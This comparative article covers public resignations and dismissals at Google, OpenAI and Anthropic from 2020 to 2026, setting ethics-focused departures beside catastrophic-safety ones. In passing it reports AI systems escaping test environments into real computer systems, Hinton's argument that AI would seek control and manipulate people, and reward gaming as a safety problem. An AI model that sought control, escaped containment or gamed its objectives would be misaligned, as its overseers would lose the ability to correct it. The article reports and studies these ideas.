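# Ethics departures and catastrophic-safety departures from AI companies compared

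## The two groups of departures and how they can be compared

A public departure from an AI company is a resignation or dismissal in which the employee openly disagrees with the employer about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does or may do. These departures fall roughly into two groups. Some of the people who left objected to damage that AI systems or their makers already do, such as discrimination, surveillance and use in war. Others feared that AI could one day kill on a mass scale or escape human control. An early and famous case is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google dismissed her in December 2020. One of the latest is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than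 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Present harms are the damage that AI systems or their makers do now. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage. Existential risk, its extreme case, is the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An ethics departure is one where the dispute was mainly about present harms, and a catastrophic-safety departure is one where the stated concern was mainly catastrophic risk. A departure is mixed if the person who left or their reasons belong to both groups. The ethics camp and the catastrophic-safety camp are the loose communities of researchers, organisations and writers around the people who leave, and they differ over which kind of harm deserves priority.

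### What AI ethics and AI safety study

The camps formed around two research fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom argued that the possible outcomes range so widely, from benevolent to catastrophic, that research on controlling superintelligence has to come first. Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction.

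The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into five engineering problems. An AI system may do damage on the way to its goal, earn a high score without doing the task, do work that people cannot fully check, take dangerous steps while it is still learning, or fail in conditions unlike those of its training. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, heavily influenced the field and treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority.

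AI ethics, by contrast, grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Its researchers mostly study systems already in use. They measure bias in data and models, ask who is legally and institutionally responsible when an automated decision hurts someone, and try to make such decisions understandable to the people they affect. Suppose a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men. A safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher would look at the history of hiring recorded in the data, and at who chose to use the program and for whose benefit. Roytburg and Miller describe the difference as one between a problem of control and a problem of justice.

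AI ethics and AI safety researchers have a good deal in common. Both want to see inside opaque models and want people to be able to supervise them. But they also have longstanding complaints about each other. Those on the ethics side make the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Engineers, in turn, complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into anything a developer can build. Roytburg and Miller also found that researchers in the two fields seldom write papers together. So when someone leaves an AI company in protest, two audiences with little practice in talking to each other are ready to interpret the departure.

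### Sorting the departures

Job titles are a poor guide to which group a departure belongs in. Coxon held no safety post and had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*), but he resigned over superintelligence and the threat to human life. Alex Turner is an alignment researcher, someone who tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but he left Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, over a military contract (Turner, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). The stated reason for leaving is therefore the better test. In a dismissal, the employer gives its own reason, so the test has to be the subject of the dispute.

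Two less obvious cases are ethics departures by this test. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and what it might do with users' confidences, which is a present harm, although Tech Brew's *One exit after another* grouped her with people "tasked with keeping AI safe". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, objected to Google's work for the US and Israeli militaries, as she told Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Her resignation letter also called the race to deploy agentic AI (systems that act on their own) "a terrible idea", but that complaint concerned the present state of society, not a future superintelligence.

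Turner stays in the mixed group. His stated reason for leaving was the contract, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But he comes from the catastrophic-safety camp, and his longer essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (15 July 2026), also discusses what the deal means for existential risk. Andreas Kirsch, a colleague who left in October 2026, is a clearer example. In a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), Kirsch called Google's oversight inadequate both for classified military work and for developing superintelligence safely.

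Two of the catastrophic-safety cases fit the group less well than the rest. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, warned of a world in peril from "interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was broken. Part of his evidence was an incident that had already happened, but he belongs in the catastrophic-safety group because he argued that OpenAI learns by trial and error and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage.

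| Group | Name | Employer | Date | Role | Exit | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Timnit Gebru | Google | early December 2020 | co-lead, Ethical AI team | dismissed (Google: accepted a resignation) | harms of large language models; hiring of women |
| Ethics | Margaret Mitchell | Google | February 2021 | co-lead, Ethical AI team | dismissed | the same research; treatment of Gebru |
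| Ethics | David Baker | Google | early 2021 | engineering director | resigned | Gebru's dismissal |
| Ethics | Vinesh Kannan | Google | early 2021 | software engineer | resigned | Gebru's dismissal |
| Ethics | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | 11 February 2026 | research scientist | resigned | advertising in ChatGPT |
| Ethics | René Mayrhofer | Google | June 2026 | director, Android platform security | resigned | Pentagon contracts |
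| Ethics | Sofia Liguori | Google DeepMind | 20 October 2026 | research engineer | resigned | US and Israeli military contracts |
| Catastrophic safety | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | May 2023 | vice president and engineering fellow | resigned | AI beyond human control |
| Catastrophic safety | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | governance researcher | resigned | OpenAI unready for human-level AI |
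| Catastrophic safety | Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | April 2024 | alignment researcher | dismissed, over an alleged leak | weak security around advanced AI |
| Catastrophic safety | Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | head of alignment | resigned | products ahead of safety |
| Catastrophic safety | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | 9 February 2026 | senior safety researcher | resigned | "interconnected crises", AI among them |
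| Catastrophic safety | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | 7 or 8 September 2026 | researcher in model training | resigned | race to superintelligence |
| Catastrophic safety | David Robinson | OpenAI | essay of 3 October 2026 | lead on launch safety reports | resigned | failures that grow with capability |
| Mixed | Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI | May 2024 | policy researcher | resigned | accountability; effects on rights and inequality |
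| Mixed | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | 9 June 2026 | research scientist | resigned | Pentagon contract |
| Mixed | Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI researcher | resigned | military use and superintelligence |

Nolan dates Coxon's post to a Monday, while the Associated Press dates it to the Tuesday. Liguori stopped working in late April, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned six months later, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021).

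The same article reports a departure that the test may wrongly exclude. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell and whom they considered an ally, resigned in April 2021. His farewell email mentioned neither of them. He may well have left for their sake, but he did not say so, so he is not in the table.

### Few cases, chosen by their publicity

The table lists only seventeen people, who are there because journalists wrote about them or they wrote about themselves. It would be easy to add others. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in late 2024 and called the race toward human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025). Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for such systems, resigned the same autumn. Among the ethics departures, at least a dozen Google employees quit over a contract for military drone software before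 Gebru's dismissal, according to Daws (2021).

Some people left without saying anything in public. An unnamed Google DeepMind employee told the BBC that "a lot of people" with strong feelings about the company's change of ethics had left, but nobody has counted them. A dispute that a company settled decently, parting with the employee on good terms, would also get little news coverage. The known cases can therefore show how particular companies behaved in disputes that became public, but not how often companies treat critics badly.

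### What else differs between the groups

The groups differ in much more than their subject, most obviously in when the departures happened. Four of the seven ethics departures date from the winter of 2020–21, and none of the catastrophic-safety departures came before 2023. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a household topic. The only year with clear cases of both kinds in the table is 2026.

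The groups divide almost as neatly by employer. Six of the seven ethics departures were from Google, and six of the seven catastrophic-safety departures were from OpenAI or Anthropic. These are different sorts of company. Anthropic has presented itself as the careful one since its founding, so an employee there who warns of catastrophe is repeating something the company has said. Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs. Gebru's paper criticised a technology behind some of Google's search results, and that criticism was not part of how Google described itself.

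The groups also differ in how people left. Google dismissed the two best-known people in the ethics group, while Aschenbrenner is the only one in the catastrophic-safety group who was dismissed. The difference matters because someone who resigns can pick the day, prepare a statement and call a reporter first, but someone who is dismissed has to respond to the company's version.

All seven people in the catastrophic-safety group are men, while four of the seven in the ethics group are women. Shortly before Google dismissed her, Gebru, who is a Black woman, had complained about slow progress in hiring women. If a newspaper or an employer treated her worse than it later treated Hinton, the cause might be her race, her sex, the subject of her work, or Hinton's far greater fame as a pioneer of the field, and we can't separate these causes by comparing only two people.

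Seniority varies widely within the groups too. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) notes that Leike ran alignment research at OpenAI, whereas Coxon was 27 and had no leadership role, according to *Meet Jacob Coxon* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Wealth is harder to observe, though it plainly affects who can afford to speak. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Liguori told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but that the risk of a lawsuit from a company of that size was another matter. An employee with several years of vested shares has more money to fall back on when facing the same choice.

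Last, the public cared much more about AI when Coxon posted than in 2021. The post came soon after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Nolan reported that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Some of those 100 million readers came because of that news and would not have read the same post in 2021.

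There are too few cases for statistical correction, so the next best method is to compare pairs that differ as little as possible. Coxon and Liguori are the most useful pair. Both were technical employees, aged 27 and 32, who resigned about six weeks apart in the same autumn, one over extinction and one over military contracts, though they differ in employer and sex. Sharma and Hitzig announced their resignations within two days of each other. Gebru and Aschenbrenner are less closely matched because they left more than three years apart, but both disputed their company's account of their exit. A contrast within the 2026 pairs deserves more trust than one between Gebru in 2020 and Coxon in 2026.

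### Two senses of vindication

Whether either camp treats the other's departures as proof that it was right depends on the claim in question. One such claim is that AI companies silence or override their internal critics. David Baker gave an early example when he resigned from Google after 16 years. His resignation letter said that Gebru's firing had "extinguished" his desire to stay. He added that Google could not say it believed in diversity and then ignore the absence of many voices inside the company, as Daws reported. A reader can accept this judgement about Google without having any opinion on language models.

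Vindication about the danger means treating another person's departure as evidence that one is right about what AI threatens. US senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted AI regulated, responded to Coxon's posts by saying that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

The two claims need different evidence. A former employee can testify to how a company treats dissent, but mostly offers an informed opinion on whether AI will cause extinction. Inside knowledge can improve that opinion. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to human-level AI and not ready for it, and an outsider could hardly have judged either point as well. But the resignation itself adds little evidence about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed there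 despite putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Someone in the ethics camp could therefore take Coxon's exit as further proof that AI companies override their critics and still think his fear of extinction is mistaken.

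## What the people who left gave as their reasons

Most of the people in both groups explained themselves in writing or in interviews. A reader can compare their explanations by asking who suffers, when and how, what the evidence is, and what the writer wants done about it. The texts differ in audience and purpose. Gebru wrote her best-known email to colleagues while she still worked at Google, so it describes a grievance rather than her reasons for leaving. Leike and Coxon wrote for the public. Sharma wrote a farewell letter and said that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing his more detailed documents.

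### Discrimination and censorship at Google

Gebru sent her email to Brain Women and Allies, a mailing list inside Google Brain, then the company's main AI research group. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the full text. Much of it concerns hiring. She wrote that about 14 percent of that year's recruits in her organisation were women, whereas her manager, Samy Bengio, had hired 39 percent women without any incentive to do so. She said people who pressed for change only made their own lives worse, and she advised her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity. She thought pressure from outside would work better, and gave the example of the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of the US Congress, which she believed had first forced technology companies to report their diversity numbers.

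The rest of the email is about a research paper that managers had ordered Gebru to retract. The criticisms of the paper were in a confidential document that her manager could read to her, but she was not allowed to know who had written it. She called this "silencing marginalized voices". The email does not mention the paper's subject or her worries about language models.

Gebru described the background in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 14 December 2020, twelve days after she lost her job. She said she had been Google's first Black woman research scientist, and that only two more had followed among hundreds of researchers. She had hoped to ignore the company's hypocrisy about diversity and get on with her research, until it ordered her to retract the paper. "And now you're coming for my work," she said. She also said that public relations and policy staff had watered down research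 results before by objecting to particular wording. Asked whether the dispute was really about the paper, Gebru said she didn't know, but doubted the paper was the only cause.

In a written statement about Gebru's firing, Margaret Mitchell wrote that it "seems" to come from the same racism and sexism that AI systems "tend to soak up". Her reasoning depends on how the Ethical AI team worked. Its members started from the future they wanted and asked what research would lead there, which meant foreseeing who might get hurt on the way. Mitchell held that a team can only do this well if its members have had different experiences and the company treats all of them as belonging. On this view, a company that drives out a Black researcher also loses someone who would have noticed faults that her colleagues miss. For example, Gebru was known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software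 misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time and made almost no mistakes with white men. Mitchell's argument about research teams is plausible, but it doesn't establish what motivated the managers who dismissed Gebru.

The colleagues who resigned in sympathy had less to say about AI. David Baker, who worked on trust and safety, focused mainly on diversity, but he also wrote that Google could not claim to want a more informed world "and then ignore how our products amplify biases", according to the farewell note quoted in *Two Google engineers quit over firing of ethical AI leader Timnit Gebru*. When Vinesh Kannan joined Google, he wrote down a personal red line, which was retaliation against a teammate who stood up for something he believed in. He thought Google had crossed it with both Gebru and April Curley, a Black recruiter, according to KEYT's *Two Google employees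 quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru’s exit*.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Dylan Baker, an engineer, also resigned from the Ethical AI team in February 2022 to join Gebru's new research institute. *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) contains both their letters. Hanna wrote that Google was "a white tech organization", referring to its rules as much as its people. For example, seemingly neutral performance reviews favoured men because they took no account of the care work that fell on women during the pandemic. An executive had told a staff meeting that Google Research could not publish even an estimate of Black women's dissatisfaction, because it employed so few that the figure might identify them. Hanna also recalled senior managers yelling at her and her colleagues when they pointed out direct harm that products were doing to a marginalised group. She did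 not name the products or the group, so readers cannot check this accusation, the most serious one about Google's technology in her letter.

Dylan Baker wrote about money more directly than any of the others. He argued that Google's leaders would not let employees influence the company if that meant departing from "ravenous, short-sighted consumption and growth at any cost".

### The argument of the disputed paper

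Most of what the Google group said about AI is in the paper itself. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. A language model is trained to predict which words come next or fill a gap, and developers had been improving these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Mitchell was a co-author under the transparent pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell.

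The argument begins with energy use. Earlier researchers had estimated that training one model, including an automated search through many possible designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The search made this an extreme case, and a single training run of BERT, a Google language model, took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. The same researchers estimated that using such a search to raise an English-to-German translation score by just 0.1 points cost about $150,000. Bender and colleagues were most concerned with who would be harmed. They asked whether it was fair that people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should suffer the climate effects of English models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi, their language.

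Bender and colleagues argued that a model trained on a huge part of the internet has not learned from everybody, because some people are left out at every step. Internet users are younger than the general population and more likely to live in rich countries. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gathered its training text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Harassment drives some people off the large sites. Developers then filter what remains. One widely used dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which removed pornography but also pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other.

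Testing the finished model for bias can't fully fix this, because testers have to know in advance which groups to check. If nobody recorded what went into the dataset, it may be too large to describe afterwards, a problem Bender and colleagues called documentation debt. They also warned that a model trained on old text preserves old attitudes after society has changed.

Their best-known claim is that a language model receives only the form of words, the strings of letters, and not their meaning. They argued that it can therefore produce fluent text without intending anything by it, and that readers supply the intention themselves because that is how people understand each other. They called the model a "stochastic parrot" because it joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

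The danger is that people mistake machine-generated text for a person's considered words. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after automatic translation turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. Extremists could use a language model to fill a message board with fake supporters and attract real ones. Models also memorize some of their training text, which can reveal people's personal details, and larger models do this more readily.

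Bender and colleagues wanted developers to report their energy use, to imagine how a project might fail before starting it, to consult the people it would affect, and to collect no more data than they could afford to document. They also wanted the field to stop treating larger models as the main way to make progress.

Most of the paper's evidence came from published research, so outsiders could judge it without any knowledge of Google. The claim about meaning is more philosophical, and it has been a poor guide to what language models would be able to do. Nolan reported that in the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing journalists on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. But the arguments about energy, biased data and privacy don't depend on that claim, and a model that understood language could still, for example, leak someone's address.

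### Losing control, and losing trust in the companies

Geoffrey Hinton left Google because he had come to believe that computer models might be better at learning than the brain. For most of his career he had thought they were less powerful. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports the argument Hinton gave in May 2023. A large model has far fewer connections than a brain, yet it holds perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. When one copy learns something, all the other copies can have the knowledge at once, whereas a physicist needs years to teach a student quantum mechanics.

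Hinton continued that someone will eventually give such systems the ability to set their own subgoals, or intermediate aims. A system will then find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost any aim. If it was clever enough to manipulate people, it could get them to operate machinery for it. The argument assumes that people fail to align the system's aims with their own and can't switch it off in time, but it doesn't assume that the system hates anyone. Hinton thought this likely because of how fast he judged the field to be moving. He had once expected AI smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but in remarks quoted by 9to5Google he said, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

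Hinton's reasons for leaving Google were partly separate from his worries about AI. He cited his age, which was 75, and said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly", as DW reported. Some of his worries were about the near term, including misinformation, and Prakash (2023) put his fear of "bad actors" in the headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. Hinton admitted that he had no remedies to offer. He said that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries competed.

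The people who left OpenAI a year later mostly took the danger as given and wrote about the company. In the thread reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, Jan Leike called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor" without arguing the point. He complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its experiments, even though OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling such machines. He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and his list of neglected subjects included "societal impact", which would also fit in a letter from Google's Ethical AI team. David Robinson's later complaint about OpenAI's "broken" culture and its reliance on trial and error resembles Leike's.

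Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on forecasting and governance. He came to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, by 2027, and thought it quite likely to end in catastrophe. According to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he wrote that he quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He also feared that people would abuse the power of AGI. He told TIME that such systems would give enormous power to whoever controlled them, and that "a sane civilization" would wait until it knew how to keep them safe. He wanted legislation too. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced AI, he co-signed a letter of protest to the governor.

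Kokotajlo, who had once trusted OpenAI, gave little evidence against it that outsiders could check. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that when he and other critics went public in June 2024, his one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The critics said that agreements with OpenAI prevented them from saying more. That may well be true, but it meant the public had to trust Kokotajlo's judgement of the company.

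Coxon was blunter in his seven posts of September 2026, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This claim was about his colleagues' beliefs, which he was in a good position to know. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, supported it in his own thread, and Nolan notes that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. So Coxon was almost certainly right that many experts are afraid. But much of their fear rests on arguments like Hinton's, which nobody can test by experiment before a catastrophe happens.

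The posts were also more careful than the headlines suggested. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under but, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he asked other employees to rethink their work. Calcalist reports that he argued preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

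Mrinank Sharma's letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, fits poorly with the other catastrophic-safety departures. Sharma listed the AI safety work he was proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, but only one sentence connects AI with the peril that worried him, and it plays down AI's part by saying the peril comes "not just from AI, or bioweapons". He feared that humanity's power was growing faster than its wisdom. He praised his colleagues warmly and said he might study poetry. His last project at Anthropic, on how AI assistants could "make us less human", is if anything closer to a present harm. Readers who took the letter as an insider's warning about superintelligence based that more on his job than on what he wrote.

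### The five questions compared

| Text | Who suffers | When | By what route | Evidence | What should be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, email and interview | women and Black employees; people at the margins whom AI affects | now | discrimination; managers who block research | hiring figures; her own experience | outside oversight; protection for whistleblowers and workers |
| Bender and colleagues | marginalised groups; victims of climate change | now and soon | energy use; biased data; trust in fluent text | published measurements; a theory of meaning | documented datasets; less pursuit of size |
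| Mitchell, statement | Gebru; people most at risk from AI | now and later | short-term thinking among senior staff | her experience as co-lead | an apology; a change in who holds power |
| David Baker, letter and interview | under-represented employees; people exposed to biased products | now | neglect of diversity | 16 years at Google | keep people like Gebru |
| Hanna, letter | people of colour, at work and as users | now | rules that favour white employees | staff data; meetings she attended | complaints and organising by workers |
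| Dylan Baker, letter | marginalised and contract workers; the public | now | growth ahead of employees' objections | over four years at Google | solidarity among workers |
| Hinton, interviews | everyone | sooner than he once thought | systems that seek control; malicious users | his judgement of technical progress | cooperation; no specific remedy |
| Leike, thread | all of humanity | with coming models | products ahead of safety | his team's lack of computing power | far more work on safety and social effects |
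| Kokotajlo, statements | everyone | around 2027 | careless development of AGI; concentrated power | forecasts; one disputed incident | regulation; waiting until AI is safe |
| Sharma, letter | the world | now | power growing faster than wisdom | his experience; documents he could not share | greater wisdom; "courageous speech" |
| Coxon, posts | everyone | by the end of the decade | a race to self-improving superintelligence | colleagues' beliefs; three years inside | perhaps a temporary ban on greater capability |
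| Robinson, essay | the public | now, and worse later | trial and error with stronger systems | an incident at OpenAI | by implication, preventing failures in advance |

The clearest difference is in who is harmed. The Google writers name particular groups and think it matters that these groups already had little power. The catastrophic-safety texts nearly always describe harm to everyone. Hinton found some hope in this, saying that "we're all in the same boat" and so people ought to be able to cooperate. Gebru's experience suggests otherwise, since Google's leaders did not share her situation.

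The ethics group tended to cite present harms and the catastrophic-safety group future ones, but the division is less neat than those labels imply. Mitchell's method was designed for foresight, and she blamed Gebru's firing on managers who cared too much about the short term. Gebru told her interviewer that ethics researchers should be involved early, while a company is still planning a product. Robinson, in the catastrophic-safety group, started from something that had already gone wrong.

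The routes to harm differ because the writers disagree about what AI can do. In the Stochastic Parrots paper, people get hurt by trusting a system that is less capable than it appears. In Hinton's account, the system is more capable than people realise. If the paper is correct, extinction by a scheming machine is a fantasy, and warnings about it help the companies by exaggerating what they sell. If Hinton is correct, studying bias in today's models leaves out the largest danger. This disagreement helps explain much of the hostility between the camps. But the two kinds of harm are compatible, since a capable system can discriminate and a system with no understanding can help someone do great damage.

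The ethics group's evidence looks stronger, partly because its subject is easier to measure. It cited hiring figures and carbon estimates, while the safety group cited forecasts and lost trust. Researchers can count wrongful arrests but have no past human extinctions to study. It is fairer to compare claims of the same kind. Hanna's claim about an unnamed product and Kokotajlo's about an untested Bing release are both insider reports of misconduct, and both are thinly supported. Leike's claim that his team was short of computing power and Gebru's that she was ordered to retract a paper are better supported, because each described something that had happened to their own team.

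The two groups proposed unexpectedly similar remedies. In 2021, Bender and colleagues wanted the field to stop pursuing ever larger models, and five years later Coxon was prepared to consider a ban on more capable ones. Following the first suggestion would probably have gone some way towards the second. Gebru, Kokotajlo and Coxon all wanted somebody outside the companies to have a say. Sharma was the exception, proposing a personal remedy that no government could adopt.

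### Whether they share one complaint

Few of the texts support both the claim that a company acted under commercial pressure and the claim that it overrode its internal critics. Both claims would have to hold to sum up all these departures as commercial pressure overriding internal critics. If that summary were right, both camps could say they had been right about the companies.

Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and he was in charge of the work that lost out. Dylan Baker made the same charge against Google, but named its "precious bottom line" rather than its products. Zoë Hitzig, quoted in Tech Brew, similarly warned that by advertising in ChatGPT, OpenAI was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". The three worked on different problems at two companies, so they probably weren't copying one another. Sharma's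 letter is less clearly about commercial pressure, because he wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" but did not say what the pressures were.

Gebru was certainly overruled, but it is less clear that she thought money was the reason. Her email doesn't mention profit. The MIT Technology Review article describes large language models as core to Google's business, which suggests a commercial motive for blocking the paper, but those are the interviewer's words. In the interview, Gebru compared universities with technology companies and found "the same sort of very racist and sexist paradigm" in both, although universities don't have Google's commercial interests. If she was right, much of what drove her to write the email would have remained without commercial pressure on Google, and an account of her exit that mentions only profit omits the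 discrimination.

Hinton thought competition made it impossible to stop, and The Decoder (2023) reports his view that Google was ultimately beholden to its shareholders. But he said the company had done nothing wrong, and he did not claim that anyone had overruled him.

Coxon's posts are the most critical, but they are the hardest to fit into this comparison. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Steven Adler had described the same problem when he left OpenAI. Even if one company wants to be careful, Nolan quotes him as saying, "others can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously". Marks gave two reasons why companies keep building: commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.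 Yet in Coxon's account, Anthropic has hardly any dissenters to override. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Gebru had described the reverse at Google, where many colleagues respected her team and some of the vice presidents "just maybe can't stand us".

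Outsiders may wonder whether believers in the theory about responsible racing are sincere, since it also allows them to become rich. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Some readers had the opposite suspicion, that talk of extinction is a way to advertise a powerful product. Coxon responded to that suspicion in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His answer clears him of a financial motive, but it doesn't show what motivates the people who stayed.

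Gebru's and Coxon's complaints call for different remedies. Gebru asked for protection for whistleblowers and workers, which might have let her publish her paper and keep her job. The same protection would have made it safer for Coxon to speak, but by his account his colleagues at Anthropic already knew what he had to tell them. If they race because they expect their rivals to, even a company that listens to every critic will keep racing unless a rule binds all the competitors at once.

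## How the companies handled the exits

Much of what passed between the companies and their critics is now public, in emails, contracts and staff memos. The fullest account concerns Google. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reconstructs Gebru's last weeks there from her recollections and notes and from interviews with colleagues, some of them anonymous.

### Google's order to withdraw the paper

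The dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper began in late November 2020, when Megan Kacholia, an executive two levels above Gebru, called her into a video meeting at short notice. By Gebru's account, Kacholia told her that product leaders and others inside Google had judged the paper unacceptable, but was vague about what was wrong with it. Gebru had about a week to withdraw the paper or remove her own name and those of several people on her team.

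Gebru had reason to be surprised, because the paper had already passed Google's internal review and she and her co-authors had submitted it to a conference. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, had known about it since the autumn. When Gebru told him about the draft, he replied that the subject was not his area of expertise but that he would learn from reading it. He also gave her a glowing annual review in October. Marian Croak, an engineering executive who sat on an internal review panel, thought the paper sounded interesting and asked for a copy.

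Kacholia passed the objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, who read them to Gebru on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's notes, the unnamed critics suggested no specific edits. They thought the paper treated its topics "casually" and gave too bleak a picture of language models, and they claimed that Google had designed all its uses of the technology to avoid the problems described. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, in which she asked how she might revise the paper instead of withdrawing it. The following Monday, Kacholia wrote back and asked Gebru to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or remove Google's name from it.

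On Tuesday 1 December Gebru offered Kacholia a deal. She would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it set up a more transparent review for future research. Otherwise she would leave Google, after taking time to make sure her team would cope. She sent her email to the Brain Women and Allies list the same day.

### A resignation that Gebru had not submitted

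Kacholia replied the following night, while Gebru was on holiday in Texas. Gebru published parts of the reply on Twitter, and Engadget's *What's going on at Google AI?* reproduces them. Kacholia refused the conditions and wrote that "we are accepting your resignation immediately, effective today". She attributed the haste to the email to the list, parts of which she called "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru first heard the news when one of her own staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned. Google cut off her work email before she got back.

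Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned. She said she had only asked for conditions, and had expected to discuss a last working day after her holiday if Google refused them. Google's account has some basis, since she had said she would leave if it refused. But she had not set a date, and Kacholia ended her employment immediately because of something Gebru had written to colleagues, which made it a dismissal.

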